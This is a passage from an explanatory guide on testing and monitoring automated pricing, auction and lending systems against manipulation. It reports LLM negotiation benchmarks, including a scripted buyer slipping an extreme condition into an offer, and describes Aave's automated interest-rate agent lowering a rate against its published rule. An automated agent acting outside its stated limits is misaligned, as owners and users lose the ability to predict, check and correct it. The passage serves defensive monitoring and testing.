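In one example, a lone bidder has a value uniform between 0 and 1, there is no reserve at first, and α = 0.10. Raising all bids by 10% produces a reserve of 0.55 and a later surplus of 0.101. Lowering them by 10% produces a reserve of 0.45 and a surplus of 0.151. The difference is −0.05 and W is 0.50, so the index is 1 − 0.05/0.10, or 0.50. For 100,000 slots worth up to a cent each, every 1% cut in bids would gain the bidder about $2.50 a day. In a second-price auction, a very small cut in bids costs almost nothing at the time, so any index below 1 means a patient bidder should lower its bids at least a little.

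*A Data-Driven Metric of Incentive Compatibility* (Deng, Lahaie and colleagues, 2020) introduced the index and applied it to data from a major ad exchange and a major search engine. In a 2021 follow-up, Deng and colleagues used over 100,000 auctions involving one bidder on one publisher's site. They chose reserves from one day's bids and measured the index on that day and the next. The policies ranked much the same on both days, so the test doesn't seem to depend on the quirks of a single day's data. But the bids came from a first-price exchange, where bidders had presumably already shaded them. Deng and colleagues argue that this hardly matters if bidders shade by a constant proportion, because the shape of the distribution stays the same. A tester can't rely on that argument if bidders shade in more complicated ways.

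The change to the bids has to be proportional. *Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (Lahaie, Muñoz Medina and colleagues, 2018) shows that adding a fixed amount to every bid can lower the best reserve price. For example, if half the bids are $1 and half are $3, the best reserve is $3. Adding $1.20 to each bid makes them $2.20 and $4.20, and the best reserve falls to $2.20. A tester who saw this might conclude that higher bids lead to lower prices.

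They also found that randomly splitting the auctions between higher and lower bids gives inconclusive results unless the split matches the groups from which the seller learns each reserve. If the seller learns one reserve per website, and a buyer raises half its bids on a site and lowers the other half, both halves face the same new reserve, so the buyer has to raise all its bids on some sites and lower all its bids on others. Lahaie and colleagues ran such tests on real display auctions and could measure the incentive even when they saw only what each ad cost, not the reserve. A seller should assume that its larger customers can run the same tests.

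Small changes won't reveal a large or well-timed lie. Feng, Schrijvers and Sodomka (2019), in *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions*, instead measure the most a bidder with value v could gain from any other bid b:

largest average of (surplus from bidding b − surplus from bidding v).

Suppose a lone bidder values an item at 0.80. In a first-price auction with no reserve, a truthful bid earns the bidder nothing and a tiny bid earns almost 0.80, so the measure is 0.80. If the seller instead charges half of the bid, a truthful bid earns 0.40 and a tiny bid still earns almost 0.80, so the measure is 0.40.

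Feng and colleagues estimate how much a bidder could gain by bidding something other than its true value, without seeing the auction's code. They divide each period's auctions into blocks. The bidder bids its true value in one block and tries a different bid in each of the others. In the next period, it tries the bids that could still plausibly turn out best, given the results so far. In simulations, this worked better than choosing bids at random. The method assumes that the auction doesn't change in response to the test, so it measures the gain within each auction but not the gain from lowering later prices.

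An even simpler check is whether a higher bid ever turns a win into a loss. If it can, no payment rule makes truthful bidding the best strategy. *On Designing a Two-stage Auction for Online Advertising* (2021) applies this check to a model that decides which ads may enter an auction. The researchers multiplied each ad's bid by each of ten factors from 0.2 to 2.0, keeping everything else the same, and looked for ads that got in at a low bid but not at a higher one. They ran a million of these tests on each of two public datasets.

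*On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms* (Milionis and Pires, 2026) proves that finding a single violation of incentive compatibility can take a number of queries that doubles with every extra bidder. With 20 bidders who can each bid high or low, that is about a million queries. Detecting that a rule is wrong for at least 1% of bid combinations takes only about 2,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But an opponent doesn't choose bids at random, and may find a rarer violation and exploit it repeatedly. An auction that passes these checks therefore still needs testing against an opponent that searches for flaws.

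The tester must also vary whatever the counterparty reports. Many advertisers give a target to bidding software instead of bidding themselves. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023) shows that an advertiser can gain by giving its software a false target, even in a second-price auction, where lying about a single bid gains nothing. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026) searches for profitable lies in auctions run by neural networks, but it considers one dishonest bidder at a time and keeps the network fixed. Sellers whose systems keep learning, or whose bidders may cooperate, need the wider tests described above.

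### What current benchmarks measure

Public benchmarks can help a builder choose a language model, but their opponents are much tamer than the ones described above.

For *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) built Bazaar, in which a language model competes with three simple programs for 24 simulated customers over about 80 rounds. In each round, the model offers every customer one of 125 product versions at a price, without knowing what the customer prefers. From round 31, half of the customers change their tastes without warning.

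The best of 11 models, Claude Opus 4.6, earned $2,976, or 32% of what a merchant could have earned by knowing every customer's preferences and the offers it had to beat. Gemini 3.1 Pro won more sales (78% against 68%) but earned $2,614 because it charged too little. A learning rule from 1933 earned $1,426, more than six of the models at their base settings. Newer models weren't reliably better. At base settings, Opus 4.7 captured 10% of the possible profit, compared with 29.5% for the older Opus 4.6. A firm should therefore repeat its tests whenever it changes models, even for an upgrade.

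Bazaar's customers always take the best offer. The model learns from their choices, but they never refuse a good price to get a lower one next time. The rival programs raise their margins after a sale and lower them after losing one, and never try to mislead the model. Bazaar's scores therefore measure how well a model learns from honest customers, which is easier than learning from customers who try to manipulate its prices.

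*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TERMS-Bench, a test of bargaining over a single price. Each of 13 models played 1,800 negotiations against a simulated counterpart whose limit, urgency and attitude it had to guess. Twelve of the models closed at least 95% of the negotiations where a deal was possible, but their average share of the available gain ranged from 52% to 69%. The other model, GPT-4o-mini, got 19%, while a script that gave up 30% of its remaining room at each offer got 39%. A builder who looked only at the share of deals closed would have missed nearly all of these differences.

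In the benchmark, Opus 4.6 earned $68,592 over 192 business scenarios, while the best script earned $48,776. GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in half of the longer sessions, which linked scenarios together and included running costs.

Most models did worst against the "adversarial" counterpart, which drives a hard bargain and sends pressuring messages. But a fixed formula sets that counterpart's prices, and another model puts them into words. The counterpart never withdraws a concession, forges documents, or studies the model's weaknesses from one negotiation to the next. Every model did worse when the counterpart's messages gave real clues to its attitude than when they gave few, which suggests that a counterpart that chose its words to mislead could do more damage.

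*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) covers more realistic deals in AgenticPay, whose 160 tasks include apartment rentals with several terms to settle and markets with several buyers and sellers. The best of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 42.3 out of 100, and average scores fell by 5.7 points when tasks had more than one buyer or seller. The main score rewards equal splits, so it's a poor guide to how well a model protects its owner. An immediate deal that creates the full possible gain scores 100 if the two sides share it equally, but 48.8 if the seller keeps 90%. The separate seller score is more relevant here, and the best model got 37.8 on it.

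AgenticPay includes one small attack, in which a scripted buyer offers the full asking price but slips an extreme condition into the text, such as a right to refunds for a century. The two models tested as sellers, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B, consistently refused. That is encouraging, but Liu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to a refusal, which they leave for future work. The buyer model described earlier, which learned to bargain through training, is a better guide to what a determined customer could do.

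### The worst permitted update

The tests so far cover harm that starts with a counterparty. A system can also cause harm by itself while obeying every limit, as Aave's price-cap update did. To find such cases, the tester copies the live system, forces through the most extreme change its limits allow, and checks who loses money.

The test copy should start from the live system's current state, including open offers, existing customers and any old reference values. It should include every program that acts on the price, and it must have no connection to the real market. The tester then moves each adjustable value to its upper and lower limits, repeats the change as often as the rate limit allows before the next human review, and tries combinations of changes.

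Suppose a lender's software is allowed to move its credit-score cut-off of 660 by up to 5 points a day, and staff review it once a week. Two people apply at each score every day. If the software raises the cut-off by 5 points each day, it refuses 10 qualified applicants on the first day, 20 on the second and so on, up to 70 on the seventh, for a total of 280. If it lowers the cut-off by the same amount each day, it approves 280 unqualified applicants, which costs the lender $140,000 at an average loss of $500 each.

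A test that recorded only the lender's losses would miss the 280 people wrongly refused. Results should therefore list the damage to each group separately. If the damage is too large, the lender can limit how far the threshold moves and run the test again. For example, limiting its total movement to 10 points a week would reduce mistakes in either direction from 280 to 130.

Pricing programs need to be tested together because a limit in one may apply before another changes the price. Suppose a shop pays 75 for an item. One program sets the price, with a floor of 80, and another takes 15% off for customers with a discount code. If the first lowers the price to 80 and the second applies the discount, the customer pays 68 and the shop loses 7 on the sale. Both programs stay within their own limits, so testing either alone would not reveal the loss. Applying the floor to the final price would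 prevent it.

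## Monitoring the live system and stopping it

Tests before launch cover only the opponents someone thought to simulate, so the owner also has to watch the live system for manipulation. The attacks described so far all leave traces in the seller's records, but each trace can also have an innocent cause.

| Attack | Trace | Innocent cause that looks the same | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
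| Shading bids to lower a learned reserve | Bids fall after the pricing rule changes | Demand falls at the same time | Bids on items with a fixed reserve |
| Misleading a price trial | Buyers refuse more often in the rounds the system learns from | Trial prices are higher than usual | Answers to the same prices in rounds the system ignores |
| Feature manipulation | Applicants bunch just above the cut-off | Applicants pay off debts until they qualify | Later repayment by those just above the cut-off |
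| Pushing a dealer's quote, as in the Timber Hill trades | One trader makes rapid small trades, then reverses | An investor splits up a large order, then sells on bad news | Whether the pattern repeats, and whether the profit comes from the dealer's own price moves |
| Exploiting pricing mistakes | A few counterparties make most of the profit | Those customers are larger or more skilled | Other counterparties' profit on similar trades |

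Bunching can be easy to see. In the lending example where half the applicants game their scores, 110 applicants would score exactly 660, compared with five at each score from 640 to 659 and ten at each score above 660.

### Comparing with a price that does not learn

A seller can tell shading from falling demand by fixing the price or reserve for a small random share of its traffic and letting it adjust to bids for the rest. Weak demand lowers bids in both groups. A bidder who shades to lower later reserves has no reason to do so where the reserve is fixed, so its bids should fall only where the reserve adjusts. This works only if bidders know which group they are bidding in, so the seller should tell them.

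Suppose the website that sells 100,000 ad slots a day to one bidder fixes the reserve at 0.20 cents on a random 5% of its pages. A truthful bidder bids above 0.40 cents for 60% of slots. If the bidder cuts its bids by 60% on the learning pages, none of those bids exceed 0.40 cents, but 60% of its bids on the fixed pages still do. If the slots are instead worth 60% less to the bidder, no bids exceed 0.40 cents in either group.

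A large bidder can defeat this check cheaply by cutting its bids by 60% on the fixed pages too. This would cost it only $2.25 a day in surplus, while the lower reserve gains it about $142 a day on the other pages. The seller would see the same fall in both groups and blame falling demand. The seller should also look at evidence the bidder can't influence, such as visitor numbers or other advertisers' bids for similar slots. Bidders with fixed budgets may also distort the comparison by moving their spending to whichever group is cheaper.

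The comparison also has to run long enough for bidders to adjust. In *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions*, Goke, Weintraub and colleagues (2021) compared publishers that switched from second-price to first-price auctions, on four dates between 2017 and 2020, with publishers that had not switched. Average prices at first rose by between a quarter and three-quarters, probably because many bidders had not yet shaded their bids enough. After the three later switches, the increase tended to fade over 30 to 60 days, though some estimates are noisy. Bids fell because of ordinary first-price shading, not an attack. A seller who checked after two weeks could have credited the new format with a gain that later disappeared.

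### How long an alarm takes

Suppose a seller makes 10,000 offers a day to returning buyers. It puts 200 of these offers in a control group with a fixed price of $10. The rest form the learning group, where it offers $10 at random another 200 times to explore prices. Buyers normally accept half of the $10 offers in both groups. The seller wants to know if acceptance of these offers falls to 45% in the learning group.

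The gap between the two daily acceptance rates has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points by chance alone, so one day's data can't reveal a real gap of that size. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, review a standard method called *CuSum*, which adds up weak evidence over time. Here it works as follows:

1. Each day, subtract the learning group's acceptance rate from the control group's, in percentage points.
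2. Divide the result by 5, then subtract 0.5.
3. Add this to a running total, and reset the total to zero if it becomes negative.
4. Raise an alarm when the total passes 6.9.

With honest buyers, the daily additions average −0.5, so the total stays near zero. With manipulation they average +0.5, so the total reaches 6.9 after about 14 days. The threshold is the natural logarithm of 1,000, which guarantees an average of at least 1,000 days before a false alarm. In general,

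days to detect ≈ ln(days between false alarms) / (gap² / (2 × variance of the daily gap)).

An alarm based on a single day's gap would need a threshold of about 15 points to match that false-alarm rate and would take 55 days on average to detect the same manipulation.

The table shows how group size affects the loss, assuming the manipulation costs the seller $500 a day and each test offer earns $0.10 less than an offer at the learned price.

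| Test offers per group per day | Days to detect | Loss before the alarm | Yearly cost of test offers | Total with one attack a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55 | $27,600 | $3,700 | $31,300 |
| 100 | 28 | $13,800 | $7,300 | $21,100 |
| 200 | 14 | $6,900 | $14,600 | $21,500 |
| 400 | 7 | $3,500 | $29,200 | $32,700 |

Doubling the number of groups halves the detection delay, and making false alarms ten times rarer lengthens it by only a third. But a firm that runs 50 of these monitors would get a false alarm about every 20 days. To keep false alarms to one every 1,000 days overall, it would have to raise each monitor's threshold to 10.8, and detection would take 22 days.

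An opponent who knows the settings can keep the gap below 2.5 points, so that the total tends to fall back to zero. A second total tuned to smaller gaps would eventually detect this, and hard bounds have to limit the loss until then. Real buyers' answers also come in clusters, so the seller should measure the normal daily variation while both groups face the same fixed price.

The loss continues after the alarm until someone corrects the price, which took more than four hours in Aave's price-cap incident by LlamaRisk's count.

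### Finding out who is responsible

After an alarm, the operator still has to identify the manipulator, and ranking counterparties by how much they gain can point to the wrong one. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from US health insurance, where the government pays insurers more for customers with more diagnoses. One insurer reports a condition in 10% of its customers when only 5% have it, and another reports it in about 14% when 12% have it. The first insurer exaggerates more, even though the second reports a higher rate.

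Chang and colleagues instead estimate what each insurer would have reported for the same customers. They simulated 20 organizations with very different customers and audited the seven that their method ranked as most suspicious. They found 86% of the five worst offenders on average, compared with 52% using a standard method that looks for unusual records. Ranking by payout alone did worse than choosing at random when customers differed most. The new method had no advantage when customers were similar.

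A seller can apply the same idea by comparing how often different buyers refuse the same items at the same prices. The method counts every unexplained difference as gaming, so a buyer with an unrecorded reason to refuse would appear to be gaming. Chang and colleagues warn about false accusations and suggest running the ranking for a while without acting on it.

### Aave's interest-rate agent

A setter can also go wrong when nobody is attacking it, so its owner should monitor its decisions as well as its counterparties. In February 2026, a month before the price-cap incident, another of Aave's automated agents lowered an interest rate when its published description called for an increase.

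Aave lends out tokens that other users have deposited. If borrowers take nearly all of them, depositors can't withdraw. To discourage this, Aave raises the borrowing rate steeply once *utilization*, the share of deposits on loan, passes a point called the kink. Above the kink,

borrowing rate = slope1 + slope2 × (utilization − kink) / (1 − kink).

Slope2 is therefore the extra interest that borrowers pay at full utilization. On Aave's main market, it had been 20% for WETH, a token version of ether. Chaos Labs' *Automation of the Slope2 Parameter via Risk Oracles* (2025) argued that sudden rate rises make borrowers unwind their positions all at once. It proposed an agent that would start with a low slope2, raise it faster the longer utilization stayed above the kink, and lower it afterwards. The agent's limits were to be "enforced mechanically, not heuristically". For WETH, slope2 started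 at 8%, and the agent could move it by up to 4 percentage points every eight hours.

LlamaRisk's *Retro* reconstructs the events from public blockchain records:

- **February 6:** Utilization passed the kink of 92%. Six hours later, when it was at 95.42%, the agent cut slope2 from 8% to 6.5%. By the formula, this lowered the borrowing rate from about 5.8% to 5.1%.
- **February 7:** The agent raised slope2 to 8.36% and then 9.75%. Chaos Labs also moved the kink to 94% by hand, which Chaos Labs' *Adjust WETH Interest Rate Curve on Aave V3* (2026) describes as temporary relief for borrowers.
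- **February 13:** After several cuts, slope2 was down to 6.73%.
- **February 14–15:** One depositor withdrew about $139 million in WETH, and utilization reached 99.85%. The borrowing rate peaked at 9.01%, close to its maximum of 9.18%. With the old slope2, the maximum would have been 22.45%.
- **February 16:** The agent raised slope2 to 9.15%, 43 hours after utilization had passed the kink again.

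LlamaRisk counts 125 consecutive hours below the stated floor of 8%, though the start and end times it gives are only 101 hours apart.

Chaos Labs replied that 8% was a starting value rather than a floor. It said it had lowered slope2 deliberately, because returns from staking ether were falling and it feared that higher rates would push heavily indebted borrowers to unwind their positions at the same time. It attributed the long gaps between updates to the rate limit and to a rule that skipped very small changes. It pointed out that Aave had made no bad WETH loans, even though more than 600,000 ETH of deposits had left since February 2.

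Some evidence supports the economic argument. In a comment on the 2025 proposal, LlamaRisk itself had found that WETH repayments jumped when the rate passed 4%, with no significant further effect at 6.5%. A rate well above 9% might therefore have brought in few extra repayments. However, Chaos Labs' *Adjustment of Slope 2 on Aave V3 Plasma* (2026), published the same week, called a maximum of about 10.5% insufficient to bring in repayments or deposits on a market without the agent.

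Chaos Labs' account of the software is less convincing. Its launch announcement said that slope2 would start at its minimum value. Before launch, LlamaRisk had asked in *Slope2 Parameter Adjustments for Risk Oracle Deployment* for a more flexible rate limit so that the agent could respond decisively, but the limit doesn't explain the delay, because it would have allowed at least five increases of 4 points each in 43 hours. Chaos Labs may have been reasonable to make the cut, but the published design did not provide for it.

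### Rules for stopping and restarting

The owner should write the stopping rules before launch, because people may disagree about whether a system is malfunctioning. The rules should treat stopping the learning separately from stopping sales. If only the learning stops, a buyer gains nothing more from misleading the system, and honest customers can still buy.

| Trigger | Immediate action |
|---|---|
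| A CuSum alarm | Stop learning, hold the current price, and investigate within a day |
| A price move that contradicts the published rule | Switch to the fixed price |
| Losses reach the planned limit | Stop sales |

A rule of the second kind, such as "slope2 must not fall while utilization is above the kink", would have caught the agent's first update on February 6.

The control group's price is a good fallback, because the seller already knows how customers respond to it and the learner never set it. If costs or demand change quickly, staff should review this price regularly so that it stays usable.

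Any one of several people should be able to stop the system, but restarting it should take two, including one who doesn't work for its supplier. If stopping it also took two people, a disagreement between them would leave a bad price in place. When a forum member asked what would happen if Aave's two required signers, LlamaRisk and Aave Labs, disagreed about a change, LlamaRisk described each side's role but didn't say how they would resolve a deadlock.

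The owner must also be able to revoke the supplier's access. According to LlamaRisk's *Chaos Risk Agents*, Aave's token holders control the agents' permissions. The agents still had permission to change settings after Chaos Labs stopped running them, and LlamaRisk planned to ask token holders to remove it.

### Removing poisoned data and compensating people

Restoring an old copy of the learned state is not enough, because the next retraining will learn from the same manipulated data again. A safer procedure is:

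1. Estimate when the manipulation began. The last day on which the CuSum total was zero is a good estimate, but allow a margin before it.
2. Restore a saved copy from before that date, along with every value that has to match it, like the ratio and date in Aave's price cap.
3. Remove all later data from the suspected buyers, including the offers they accepted.
4. Retrain a test copy and run it against the attack that got through.
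5. Restart with tighter rate limits and a larger control group.

Removing only suspicious refusals would make demand look too strong. If honest buyers accept 500 of 1,000 offers and the seller deletes 100 of the refusals, the acceptance rate will appear to be 56% instead of 50%, and the learner will set its price too high.

If the system overcharged customers, the owner can recalculate each sale at the fallback price and refund the difference without waiting for complaints. Refunds should also cover any fees that the wrong price triggered. The owner can offer the proper price for a limited time to people who turned down an inflated one. A lender can reconsider applicants it wrongly refused.

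Reclaiming money from suspected manipulators is riskier, because the evidence may point to the wrong people and, as the Norwegian judgment shows, exploiting a badly designed program isn't always illegal.

### The harm a pause can do

Aave's response to a theft in April 2026 shows how stopping a market can affect people who did nothing wrong. An attacker forged a message between two blockchains to obtain 116,500 rsETH, a token backed by ether, then deposited most of it on Aave and borrowed about $191 million in WETH. Aave service providers' *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) describes how Aave began freezing rsETH within 90 minutes. This stopped new deposits and loans but still allowed repayments. Aave also froze WETH on six markets on April 20.

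By then, borrowers held nearly all the WETH on five blockchains, so depositors could not withdraw. Liquidators could collect only claims on the empty pools, which slowed liquidations. A freeze that blocks new deposits can prolong such a shortage, although the freeze did not cause this one.

The incident report also recommended pausing a fund in which users staked WETH deposits to cover Aave's losses. Users had given notice to withdraw 18,922 of the 23,507 WETH in the fund. A pause would have kept the WETH in the fund but switched off automatic payouts, leaving token holders to arrange any coverage themselves. If the pause had lasted more than 22 days, everyone who had given notice would have had to give it again.

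Emergency settings can also stay in place too long, so they should expire unless someone renews them. On April 19, Aave's managers cut the maximum WETH rate to 3% on several smaller markets. One of these, Mantle, was still fully lent out on May 18. That day, LlamaRisk's *Risk Stewards* (2026) proposed restoring slope2 to 8% to attract deposits and encourage repayments. The low rate was probably not the only cause, because rsETH holders had been unable to redeem their tokens.

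An opponent may trigger a pause on purpose if it prefers the fallback terms. Suppose the learned price has risen to $12 while the fallback is still $10. A buyer of 500 units a day saves $1,000 for each day at the lower price. A buyer who receives nearly all the seller's offers could set off the CuSum alarm in one day by refusing about three-quarters of the offers it would normally accept. The seller can limit how much any one buyer adds to the running total. It can also hold the current price after a CuSum alarm, as in the table of triggers, which removes the buyer's reward for setting off the alarm.

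Large depositors have a similar opportunity in lending markets. The 2025 slope2 proposal notes that one depositor held about 45% of an Aave pool, and that a large depositor can withdraw part of its money to push up the interest rate on the rest. If utilization is 80%, withdrawing 13% of the pool raises it to 92%. A rule that froze the market at that level would let the depositor choose when the freeze began.

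### What an outside reviewer needs to see

A log of prices shows what a system did but not why. LlamaRisk could read every value of slope2 on a public blockchain but couldn't tell whether the cut to 6.5% was a fault, a changed setting or a human decision. In its report for February, Chaos Labs (2026) counted 29 slope2 updates but did not mention the dispute.

To check a decision, an outside reviewer needs:

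- the data the system used, with the time it arrived
- the version of the code and all its settings, including limits
- changes that the system calculated but did not make, and the reason
- manual overrides, with the name of the person responsible
- results from the control group
- a way to rerun past decisions and check that they produce the same prices.

The record of skipped changes would have helped in February, when slope2 stayed at 9.75% for 97 hours. Chaos Labs said the agent had skipped changes that were too small, but outsiders could not verify this.

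Publishing all of this would help opponents as well as reviewers. In its *Post-Mortem* of the price-cap incident, LlamaRisk asked to review the agents' tests privately, which would protect the supplier's methods. After the slope2 dispute, it had asked for a public register of each agent's settings. A seller can publish its hard bounds and any changes to them, while showing its alarm thresholds only to the reviewer.

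The reviewer also needs the power to block a change before it takes effect. LlamaRisk gained this power in April 2026, but it now also proposes Aave's risk settings, so Aave Labs has to provide the independent check.
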